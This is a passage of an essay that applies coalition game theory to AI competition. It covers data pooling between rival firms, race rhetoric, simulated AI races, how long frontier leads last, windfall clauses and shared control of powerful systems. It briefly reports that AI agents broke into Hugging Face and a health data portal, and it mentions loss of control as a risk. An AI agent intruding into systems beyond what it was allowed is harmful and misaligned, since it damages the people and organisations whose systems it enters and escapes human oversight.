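A stable set doesn't determine who will be left out, but the players may decide using almost any difference between them. In *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, Tremewan (2010) sorted people into groups by their taste in paintings and then had three of them divide a sum of money by majority vote. When two came from one group and the third from the other, the third earned significantly less, largely because the other two more often split the money between themselves. AI developers could plausibly choose partners in the same way, based on nationality or a shared view of safety.

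Strength can also count against a player. Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021), in *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, found in a laboratory and on two online platforms that the bargainers with the most resources were often excluded. Strong players asked for more, and weak players expected this, so the weak players turned to each other from the start. This resembles the case in which powers of 3, 4 and 5 shut out a 10, but there the weaker players exclude the 10 because it might later throw them out, not because it would ask for more.

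Repeated dealings seem to make cooperation easier. In *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games*, Nash, Nagel and colleagues (2012) had three people play the same kind of coalition game over many rounds. A player could hand their power to another, who then acted as agent and divided the proceeds. Agents were tempted to keep more for themselves, but the other players tended to vote out selfish agents. The groups were quite successful at reaching efficient outcomes.

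In a single round, a strong agent often divided the money roughly according to the Shapley value, which pays each player its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. But over all the rounds, the differences were small, and equal division was the best prediction for about 80% of groups. These players could reward and punish each other later, unlike the Hawaii students, who faced new opponents in each game. Developers and states also meet repeatedly, but a decisive lead would end the repetition and remove much of the reason to behave well.

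The Hawaii students played for their own money, so they lost nothing just because someone else earned more. Laing and Morrison's subjects competed for rank, and they also formed coalitions. Bargaining experiments with two people mostly concern whether they will agree, but with three or more, as *The Online Coalition Game* points out, the question is often who will agree and who will be left out.

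An empty core therefore suggests that someone may be shut out or that the terms won't last, more than it suggests that nobody will cooperate. How much is lost as a result depends on why the core is empty. In the factories and laundry example, any pair achieves $4,000 of the possible $5,000 gain, so leaving one firm out wastes only a fifth of it. When concern for being ahead empties the core of the 1, 3, 6 game, a pair achieves only 1 unit of the possible gain of 3, so leaving one developer out wastes two-thirds.

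## Data and model sharing between firms that sell to the same customers

In *federated learning*, several data holders train one model without handing over their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model, which a central server usually combines. Banks could use this method to predict more accurately who will repay a loan, but they would then use the shared model to compete for the same borrowers.

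### When only accuracy matters

*Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) leaves out competition. Each participant, such as a hospital, wants accurate predictions for its own cases and loses nothing when another participant's predictions improve. Data from other hospitals reduce a hospital's random error, but they also bias its predictions if their patients differ from its own.

Suppose M participants with n samples each combine their results into a single model. Each one's expected error is

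μ/(Mn) + σ²(M − 1)/M,

where μ measures the noise in the data and σ² measures how much the participants really differ. Donahue and Kleinberg set μ at 10 and σ² at 1. With five samples each, a participant's error is 2 alone, 1.5 in a pair and 1.33 in a trio, so the full pool is the only stable arrangement. With 25 samples each, the error is 0.4 alone, 0.7 in a pair and 0.8 in a trio, so all three work separately. The switch comes at n = μ/σ², or ten samples here.

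Pooling fails in the second case because everyone has to use the same model. If each participant can weight the others' models as it likes, the full pool is always in the core. A participant can give an unhelpful partner a weight of zero, so no smaller group can offer it anything better. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021) proves that even when participants must share one model, the worst stable arrangement has at most nine times the error of the best arrangement.

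### Competing for a fixed revenue

Suppose three firms sell to the same customers, who spend 1 in total and divide it among the firms in proportion to quality. A firm's quality is 1 if it works alone, 2.5 if it pools data with one other firm and 4 if all three pool. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | Quality of the three products | Revenue of each partner | Revenue of the firm left out |
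|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 1, 1, 1 | none | 1/3 each |
| Two firms pool | 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 5/12 | 1/6 |
| All three pool | 4, 4, 4 | 1/3 | none |

Full pooling makes every product four times as good, but each firm earns the same as before. Two firms that leave to form a pair earn 5/6 together, more than their combined 2/3 in the full pool, so they leave. The pair and the firm left out always earn a total of 1, which makes the game constant-sum. The game is also essential, so its core is empty even if the firms can pay each other. Only the customers gain from the full pool. The average unit of spending buys a quality of 4 in the full pool, compared with 2.25 when a pair forms and 1 when nobody pools.

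The core is no longer empty if pooling among all three firms makes the market at least 25% larger than it would be if only two pooled, perhaps because better products attract new customers. Each firm could then receive at least a third of 1.25, or 5/12, so none would earn more in a pair.

A strong fourth firm that sells to the same customers and can't join the pool can have the same effect without any growth. If its quality is 4, the full pool takes 12/16 of the revenue and a pool of two takes 5/10, so each partner gets 1/4 either way. If its quality is above 4, the three do best by staying together, because they can win revenue from the fourth firm instead of from each other.

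### Data as a means of payment

The example assumes that firms can pay each other in cash. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies firms that can trade only data. Each firm chooses what fraction of its data to give to each of the others, and an exchange can be in the core even if it leaves some firms out.

Tang and colleagues prove that a core always exists if all customers buy from the firm with the best model and firms that tie for best split the customers equally. With three similar firms, two can pool their data and take half the market each. The third can't profitably draw either of them away, as in the majority game when partners must share the prize equally, so the arrangement is stable even though it leaves one firm out.

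If market share follows quality more smoothly, the core can be empty even when firms cannot pay each other in cash. Suppose A and B have pooled their data in the example and C is alone. C offers A all its data and asks in return for only enough to raise its own quality from 1 to 1.2. A still has a quality of 2.5, but B drops back to 1. A's revenue rises from 0.42 to 0.53 and C's from 0.17 to 0.26, so both accept. The unequal exchange serves as a side payment, and B now has a reason to make a counteroffer.

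Tang and colleagues also measure how unstable such markets are. They find that full pooling is always the exchange that gives groups the least to gain by leaving. With the qualities in the example, a pair that left the full pool could still raise its members' revenue by 25%, which matches the growth needed to restore the core. If a firm's quality is proportional to the data it receives from others, this gain approaches 21% as the number of firms grows. It approaches 33% if market share follows the square of quality, so a full pool is harder to hold together when customers respond more strongly to quality.

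One remedy is to require every group to split its revenue equally among its members. Tang and colleagues prove that a core then exists. In the example, C could offer A only half of 5/6, the same amount A already gets with B. But C is still left out, and the customers still don't get the best products.

### When a better model earns more

Total profit may grow when firms' models improve. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) defines a firm's profit as its share of customers multiplied by the chance that a visiting customer buys. A better model raises both.

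The paper proposes a contract that improves every firm's chance of a sale by the same proportion. The firm with the most data receives all the other firms' data, while the others receive only part of the available data. Relative market shares stay the same, and every firm's profit grows by the same percentage. In simulations using Expedia hotel searches, the gain ranged from 8% for two very unequal firms with an easy prediction task to 68% for many similar firms with a hard one.

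A firm might try to hide some of its data so that its rivals' models improve less. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that this doesn't benefit the firm if additional data have diminishing returns. The Expedia data didn't fit that assumption perfectly, but a firm could still gain at most 0.04% when it alone under-reported and at most 1.4% when two firms did.

These gains are relative to no sharing, so a subgroup might still do better by leaving the pool. Suppose each of the three firms in the example sells to 10% of its visitors when it works alone and 25% when it shares with one other firm. For every 100 customers in the market, each member of a pair makes 10.4 sales. In the full pool, each firm gets only a third of the customers, so it must sell to at least 31.25% of them to match that. The full pool is stable if the rate is 40%, but at 30% a pair leaves, even though each firm makes 10 sales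 in the full pool and only 3.3 with no sharing. Diminishing returns to data therefore make a pool less stable, because the last firm to join adds too little.

Ordinary federated learning is poorly suited to a contract that gives firms different amounts of data. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) points out that all participants receive the same final model, even though they then use it to compete with each other. The firm that started with the best model therefore loses its lead.

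### Firms with unequal data

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023) ask in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* when the firm with more data would agree to share. In their main model, two firms share either all their data or none, and each agrees to share only if it expects a higher profit. More data lower a firm's production costs, and the firms then compete by choosing how much to produce. They assume that the firms' data are equally useful, training is free and no law restricts sharing.

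The larger firm agrees to share data only if the smaller firm brings enough of its own. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that the smaller firm can bring less when the products are less similar or the learning task is harder, meaning that costs fall more slowly as data accumulate. The table uses their condition to show the share of the combined data that the smaller firm must hold, with similarity running from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones.

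| Similarity of the products | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 31% |
| 1 | 41% | 40% |

In these cases, the similarity of the products matters much more than the difficulty of the task. If the firms can share part of their data, the smaller firm shares all of it, while a much larger competitor shares almost none.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also consider customers who spend a fixed amount on the two firms' identical products. In this case, the firm with more data never gains by sharing. For example, if its unit cost is 2 and its rival's is 3, it keeps 36% of that spending as profit and its rival keeps 16%. After sharing, each keeps 25%. Their joint profit falls from 52% to 50%, so the rival can't afford to compensate the firm with more data. The customers get all the benefit, as in the three-firm example.

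In simulations with three or more firms, groups were smaller when products were more alike and tasks were easier. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that at least one division into groups is always stable if firms leave only when they would gain no matter how the others regroup. But this definition of stability can include implausible groupings. Suppose the first of three firms has far more data than the second, and the second has far more than the third. A pool of the first two counts as stable, although the first would earn more if all three worked separately. The first firm stays only because it fears that the other two would pool without it, even though the second would not want to.

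*MarS-FL* (Wu and Yu, 2021) models market share directly. Some customers stay loyal to their firm and some leave the market. The rest, along with any new customers, choose among the firms in proportion to how much each firm's model has improved. Sharing is viable if no firm loses more market share than it will tolerate.

Larger firms need more of the improvement to keep their customers. Suppose a firm has 60% of the market, 80% of every firm's customers are loyal, 2% leave, and newcomers equal 10% of the original market. The firm must get 60% of the total improvement to keep its share, or about 41% if it will accept losing five percentage points. Wu and Yu find that sharing is viable in a wide range of markets, especially mature ones with loyal customers, where there are fewer customers to win.

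This result is less encouraging than it seems, because it depends on the assumption that firms will tolerate a loss, and the analysis doesn't cover whether a subgroup of firms could do better on its own. It also assumes that customers respond to improvement instead of quality, so a firm with an excellent model could lose customers to a firm whose model is poor but improving faster.

How unequal firms would sustain a pool is still partly an open question. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026), which draws on robotics, suggests that firms with the most data may produce most of the shared learning while high-cost firms free-ride on it.

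### Relative pay as a defence against collusion

If concern for relative profit discourages cooperation, it could also discourage price-fixing. In 1996, the economist Carl Lundgren proposed that firms pay their managers according to relative profits to prevent collusion. His patent, *Method and apparatus for preventing oligopoly collusion*, explains that this puts managers in a zero-sum game, so they gain nothing when collusion raises everyone's profits.

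Suppose two firms earn 10 each when they compete and 15 each when they fix prices. A manager paid on profit gains from fixing prices, but a manager paid on the firm's lead over its rival is paid the same either way, because the lead is zero in both cases. If a firm could earn 18 by secretly undercutting the agreed price, leaving its rival with 6, the second manager would also have a strong reason to cheat, because the firm's lead would rise to 12.

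But such pay gives managers just as little reason to pool data and improve both firms' products. With three firms, two managers could still gain by cooperating against the third.

Paying managers based on how their firm performs relative to its competitors doesn't reliably indicate that the firms are competing. Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo (2020) find in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion* that cartel members are more likely than other firms to use such pay. They argue that it tempts managers to sabotage competitors, and that a cartel limits this sabotage, which makes the pay less harmful to use.

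Pooling data gives firms something better or cheaper to sell, whereas price-fixing raises profits by making customers pay more for the same product. The two are easiest to separate when firms share data but still set their prices and output independently, as in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model. In that model, sharing between two firms whose costs are already similar raises the combined benefit to firms and customers. A data pool can become harmful if its members also use it to coordinate prices.

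Higher profits are not evidence of which kind of agreement the firms have made. In the fixed-revenue example, the full pool is best for customers but doesn't raise any firm's profit, while two firms raise their profits by keeping the third out.

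## Do race language and current AI competition fit the theory?

The core can be empty because players care a great deal about being ahead, or because they are competing for a decisive prize that partners can't share. To apply either result to AI, we need to know how much developers and states care about position, whether they expect a lead to be decisive, and whether these concerns and expectations keep them from pooling resources.

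### What officials and executives say

People described AI development as a race well before ChatGPT. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such language could make conflict between states more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety.

In the United States, race language has since become official. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a commission that advised Congress in 2024 to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. It also cites the government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In June 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). By September he was saying that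 if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

Taken literally, Bessent's statement describes a state whose positional weight, θ, is close to 1. But θ measures what a player would give up to improve its position, and making a speech requires no such sacrifice. The core of the 1, 3, 6 game is empty when θ exceeds 2/3. At that threshold, a developer would pay about 67 cents to make each of its rivals lose a dollar. Bessent didn't say what the United States would give up to widen its lead.

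Speakers may also talk about a race for other reasons. President Donald Trump has aimed similar warnings at people who want to restrict data centres or slow AI development. OpenAI has argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China. A company that cared only about profit would also have reason to make that argument.

People who sincerely fear China may not value being ahead for its own sake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that advocates of racing most often fear that an authoritarian state would use AI to dominate the world permanently. On this view, a lead is a means of preventing that domination.

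The official statements also concern only one rival, and a game between two players who gain from pooling always has a nonempty core. Fear of China may help explain why the United States sees little to gain from pooling with it, but we can't infer from that fear whether a larger pool would be unstable.

There is less evidence that China sees itself in such a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment showed it racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that year that no AGI race was under way anywhere, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many frontier models had open weights, which anyone could download. The American statements of 2026 are more recent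 than that assessment, but they do not by themselves show that a race is under way.

Companies can also race for profit without caring about rank. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that the first company to develop a technology may be able to patent it, lock in customers and secure scarce hardware and staff. Companies that enter later can build on the leader's research and know more about the market. Askell and colleagues cite studies that found the benefits of entering later often outweigh those of going first. A developer that hurries may simply have overestimated the profit from being first.

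### Forty-three simulated races

Simulation games can show what people do when they play rival governments and companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

Two of the four teams represent states and two represent technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI technologies to research, without knowing what the others will do. It can keep its actions or research secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, based partly on each team's budget and military, diplomatic and cyber power. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and under some conditions everyone loses. The ending usually depends on a dice roll that determines whether the most advanced AI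 is safe.

When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority themselves. American companies typically formed a bloc with the United States, and Chinese companies with China. The losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The two states sometimes negotiated near the end, but they usually failed to find terms that suited both, and when they did agree, someone often cheated.

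These blocs differ from the pairs in the majority game, where any partner will switch for a better offer. If nationality decides who works with whom, the four teams are effectively two players. Agreements between them failed mainly because of mistrust and deception, as in a prisoner's dilemma, not because an outsider offered someone a larger share.

The games also only weakly support the idea of a single winner. More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". But a facilitator could introduce a research breakthrough open to every team, which made a simultaneous finish more likely.

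The results partly reflect the game's design. Three of the paper's four authors created the game, ran the sessions and drew the lessons from their recollections, as they acknowledge. They had filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and the designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments acted early. The game also set conditions for winning, so we can't infer from the players' behaviour how much real governments care about position.

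### Would a lead be decisive?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing, but they first set out the case for it. AGI could do most or all work, which would greatly speed up economic and technological progress. A state that controlled AGI while its competitors didn't could turn this advantage into military superiority. If a hostile state might get AGI first, racing seems to be the only protection.

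Some advocates want a group of allies to win together. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead by securing its supply of chips and limiting its adversaries' access to them. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. These offers would work as side payments, and the coalition might give up little by making them, since new medicines and scientific knowledge are largely non-rival. But military control is rival, and the members would still have to agree on how to divide it.

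Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would be decisive unless it was very large. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They give several reasons why a large lead may be hard to get or keep:

- **Diminishing returns.** If extra computing power and data improve the best models less and less, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it.
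- **Copying.** A rival can train its own model on a leader's answers, a method known as *distillation*, or steal the model outright. On a five-level scale of security, people generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, while stopping the most capable states would require level 5.
- **Attack.** A state that expects to be dominated may sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres before that happens.
- **Loss of control.** Very rapid progress makes it more likely that nobody controls the leading AI, in which case no state has the advantage.

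They acknowledge that none of this is conclusive. Better security could prevent theft, for example, and states may not be willing to attack.

They also show how these doubts change the payoffs in a race between two states. They use the numbers only to show which outcomes a state prefers.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
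| With the dangers of racing counted | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about a decisive lead as well | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first two rows, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. For the last row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. If racing alone were worth slightly less, say 2.5, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

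Their case therefore depends on how much a state can influence its rival's choice. They argue that a state makes its rival less likely to race by holding back, and that deterrence and verified agreements can reduce the chance further. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development could be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no final technology to reach. They cite work suggesting that such races tend to produce one entrenched leader, and that a leader far in front has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

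### How long leads have lasted

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, by Epoch's count, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch published the count in mid-2026, so it doesn't cover later models.

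The leading company changes much less often than the leading model. The table lists the models that took the top score from August 2025 to June 2026.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 |
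| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 |

OpenAI led for all but about three weeks of this period, mostly by replacing its own models, but its lead was often tiny. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161.0, only 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so nobody could say with confidence from these figures which company was ahead.

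Between countries, the lead has not changed hands. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. It also reports that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. An American official and an American developer could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same index about how secure a lead is.

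Short leads are evidence against a decisive advantage so far, since a company that had one could have stopped its rivals from catching up, but they are not evidence that a pool would have a core. Suppose that being in the lead is worth a fixed amount each week. A coalition's payoff then depends on the share of weeks it would lead, rather than on its chance of winning a single prize. If two of three equal developers could lead more than two-thirds of the time by working together, they would still do better by leaving an equal three-way split. We can't tell from the index whether they could, because it ranks models and not the resources behind them.

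Leads could last longer if AI does more of the research. Suppose a rival is four months behind on the same path. If each new capability level takes four months, the rival is one level behind. If AI cuts the time per level to eight days, the same delay leaves the rival 15 levels behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a 15-level gap as an example of a lead that might be decisive.

The delay could also grow, because the developer with the best model would have the best AI to help with its research. Suppose AI doubles the leader's research speed, while the follower's weaker AI raises the follower's speed by half. Measured at the old rate, the leader makes 24 months of progress in a year and the follower makes 18, so a four-month lead grows to ten months. If the leader kept its best model for internal use, the model would also be harder to copy by distillation, and an index of released models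 might not show how far ahead the leader was.

None of this will happen if each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, or if rivals can steal the leader's models. But even though leads have been short so far, future ones may be longer, and developers who expect this may already be acting on it.

### What developers and states have done

In September 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, but not to pool computing power, data or research.

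Trump does not want to share the American lead, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to disclose to each other.

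In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

Two states that cared only about their lead over each other would gain nothing from a warning system that helped both equally. The agreement is some evidence that they care about more than position, perhaps because both fear an accident. By September, AI agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Australian health data portal. But the evidence is weak, because talking requires little of either side. The agreement was also part of a broader deal that included tariff cuts on $30 billion of trade, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline*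 explains, so either side might have accepted it to get something else.

The developers' conduct is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

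The new condition shows that rivals' progress affects Anthropic's choices, but it doesn't imply a high θ. A developer that cared only about its lead wouldn't pause even when it was well ahead, because pausing would let others catch up. The policy makes more sense for a developer that values safety but sees little point in stopping while others continue. Concern about lost revenue could lead to the same policy. The condition may rarely be met if the best models stay close in capability.

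Amodei called for slower progress in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, endorsed the essay, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed.

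If OpenAI cared only about being ahead, it could have let Anthropic alone bear the burden of admitting evaluators. Altman's promise suggests that other things matter too, perhaps safety or just OpenAI's reputation with regulators. But each company can admit evaluators by itself, so these promises don't show that the companies could agree on a common pace. A developer that refused to slow down would gain ground on all the others.

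OpenAI's treatment of Cursor, which makes software for programmers, looks more like positional behaviour. After SpaceX, the maker of Grok, bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. OpenAI would lose a customer but also hurt a rival, and a player with a high θ would be willing to make that sacrifice. But a company that cared only about profit might do the same if it feared that SpaceX would use Cursor to learn from the company's models. To estimate θ, we would need to know how much revenue OpenAI expected to lose and how much it expected to save by preventing copying.

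Other cases show that rivals can work together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that OpenAI partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Alphabet, in an industry where developers need enormous computing power. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, which competes directly with Anthropic. These partnerships don't fit well with the idea that competition for position blocks all pooling. They fit better with an empty core, but they would also form if the companies had different things to trade, such as chips and expertise.

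### Other reasons rivals don't pool

Competition law could stop developers from pooling resources even if none of them cared about relative position. An agreement between rivals to slow development or limit what they sell might be illegal, and their lawyers could stop the talks before anyone discussed how to divide the gains. Giving developers a legal exemption would test this explanation. If the law was the main obstacle, a broad pool should become possible. If the core was empty, we would expect pairs or small groups, with outsiders trying to draw members away.

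Secrecy is harder to separate from rivalry. A developer may refuse to share its methods because a partner could use them to take its customers, which is an ordinary concern about profit, or because a partner could overtake it. A developer worried only about secrets should still be willing to rent spare computing power to a rival, since this need not reveal how its models work. A developer with a high θ might refuse even at a profitable price, because the rival would gain too.

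Joint projects can also take more work than they are worth. Laboratories may use incompatible software, and managing a combined research team takes time. If these difficulties were the main obstacle, we would expect companies that don't compete with each other to avoid pooling too.

Distrust can prevent a deal even when a stable division exists. If distrust is the main problem, better verification should lead to more pooling. Verification wouldn't help with an empty core, because two partners who have a better offer can leave openly, without breaking any promise.

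The most direct evidence of an empty core would be a series of proposed pools that failed because some members had better offers elsewhere. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor slightly resembles this, since Cursor relied on OpenAI's models and then joined one of OpenAI's rivals. But Cursor was a customer rather than a member of a pool, and a single acquisition is not a cycle of offers. The absence of a pool is not enough to show an empty core, because the law, secrecy, cost and distrust would also prevent one from forming.

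## Agreements that change the prize

Developers who can't agree on a stable division can try to change what they are dividing. Before anyone has won, they could agree to share the winnings or control of the winning system, bring in outside money, or prevent anyone from getting ahead. Each agreement changes a different part of the model, so we can check whether it would make the core nonempty.

### Sharing the winnings

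A *windfall clause* is a company's promise to give away a large part of any extremely large profits it earns from AI. The company makes the promise before it has a serious prospect of earning such profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest rates that work like income-tax brackets. A company would give away none of its profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. In their example, a company that earns $5 trillion when the world produces $268 trillion owes $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

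The clause is meant mainly to spread the benefits of AI, but it might also give companies less to fight over by shrinking the prize. Suppose the winners of the majority game must share a fraction t of the prize equally among all three developers. A winning pair then gets 1 − t/3 and the loser gets t/3. These still add up to 1, so the game remains constant-sum, and the core is empty unless t is 1. Even if the developers share 90% of the prize, they will still fight over the other 10%.

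Competitors can share less of the prize if pooling has other benefits. If each of three competitors also produces 1 alone, any pair produces 3 and all three together produce 6, the core is non-empty as long as the unshared part of the prize is worth no more than 3. With a prize of 12, they would have to share at least three-quarters of it.

A shared danger can also make the core non-empty. If a race destroys the whole prize with probability r and pooling is safe, this happens when r ≥ (1 − t)/(3 − t).

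| Part of the prize shared in advance | Race risk needed for a core |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Half | 20% |
| Three-quarters | 11% |
| Nine-tenths | 5% |

The same figures apply if the shared part goes to good causes and each developer values that money a third as much as money it keeps. Sharing 10%, as in O'Keefe and colleagues' example, would lower the required risk only from 33% to 31%.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Losing is less bad for a firm when the winner gives much of the prize away, so the clause works like a reduction in enmity. Suppose there are two firms, neither knows its own or the other's capability, μ and e are both 1, and both firms value donations at a third, as before. The risk of disaster is then 50% with no clause, 33% if they pledge half the prize, and zero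 if they pledge three-quarters. Pledging three-quarters also raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.375. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous.

But a windfall clause that makes the race safe also removes the danger that could keep two developers from leaving the pool. If the race carries no risk and a quarter of the prize is still unshared, two of three developers will leave to take that quarter. A windfall clause is therefore better at making a race safer than at holding a pool together.

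It may also be impossible to make the winner pay. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that the clause alone could stop a firm intent on breaking it. Bova and colleagues note that a winner may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They suggest a contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs, and find that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. That finding applies to firms that are still racing, not to one that has already won. O'Keefe and colleagues also want a company to owe small payments as it approaches windfall profits, which would test its willingness to pay while others might still be able to respond.

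A promise to limit the prize can fail long before anyone wins. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns, and its *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that this gave the company less reason to "capture value without bound" by deploying something dangerous. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* reports that investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a business with no cap on profits. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with two state attorneys general to become a more traditional for-profit company. A company that limits its own prize may struggle to raise money against rivals that don't, so there is good reason to apply such limits to everyone.

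### Promising to help the leader

In its charter, OpenAI makes another kind of promise, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

In the majority game, such a promise can create a core by preventing a developer from switching sides. Suppose A is ahead and C has promised to help A for nothing. B can no longer win C over with a better offer, so A is sure of the prize. The only division in the core therefore gives A all of it.

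Three equal developers might all sign such a promise before they know who will lead, because each has a one-in-three chance of leading, the same as its chance of winning a race, and they would avoid the danger of racing. The promise is harder to keep once a developer has fallen behind. Suppose it still has a 30% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and racing carries a 15% risk of one. If it gets nothing for helping, it will prefer to race unless its loss from a catastrophe would be at least 1.7 times the value of the prize.

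The charter also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is close enough and shares its values. A company that thinks it is the most careful could conclude that no rival qualifies. Outside evaluators could make that judgment instead, but this would work only if the company obeyed them when it had the most to lose.

OpenAI's own commitment now looks weaker. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reports that the principles OpenAI published in April don't mention stepping aside. In them, OpenAI instead says it expects to work with other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, but in *Our principles* OpenAI allows for changes to its operating principles and promises only to be open about those changes.

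### Sharing control

If only one party can control a powerful AI system, the others have a reason to build their own first. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger argue that developers could reduce this pressure by designing systems that several parties can steer. Such a system might, for example, take account of several users' beliefs and values.

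Such an agreement would make the prize less rival. Suppose a pair would beat the third developer 80% of the time, and half of the control is worth 0.5 to each member of the pair. Each can then expect 0.4 from leaving the full pool, so the pair will stay if a three-way share is worth at least 0.4 to each of them. An equal three-way share of a fixed prize is worth only 0.33. A share can be worth 0.4 if the partners care about different decisions, because each can then control the ones that matter most to it. If the pair is certain to win, a three-way share must be worth 0.5, as much as a two-way share, which is much harder to achieve.

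Two partners might also turn on the third after all three have built the system. Critch and Krueger suggest letting any member of a governing committee shut the system down. This would stop two members from using it against the third, but it would also let any member demand concessions from the others by threatening a shutdown.

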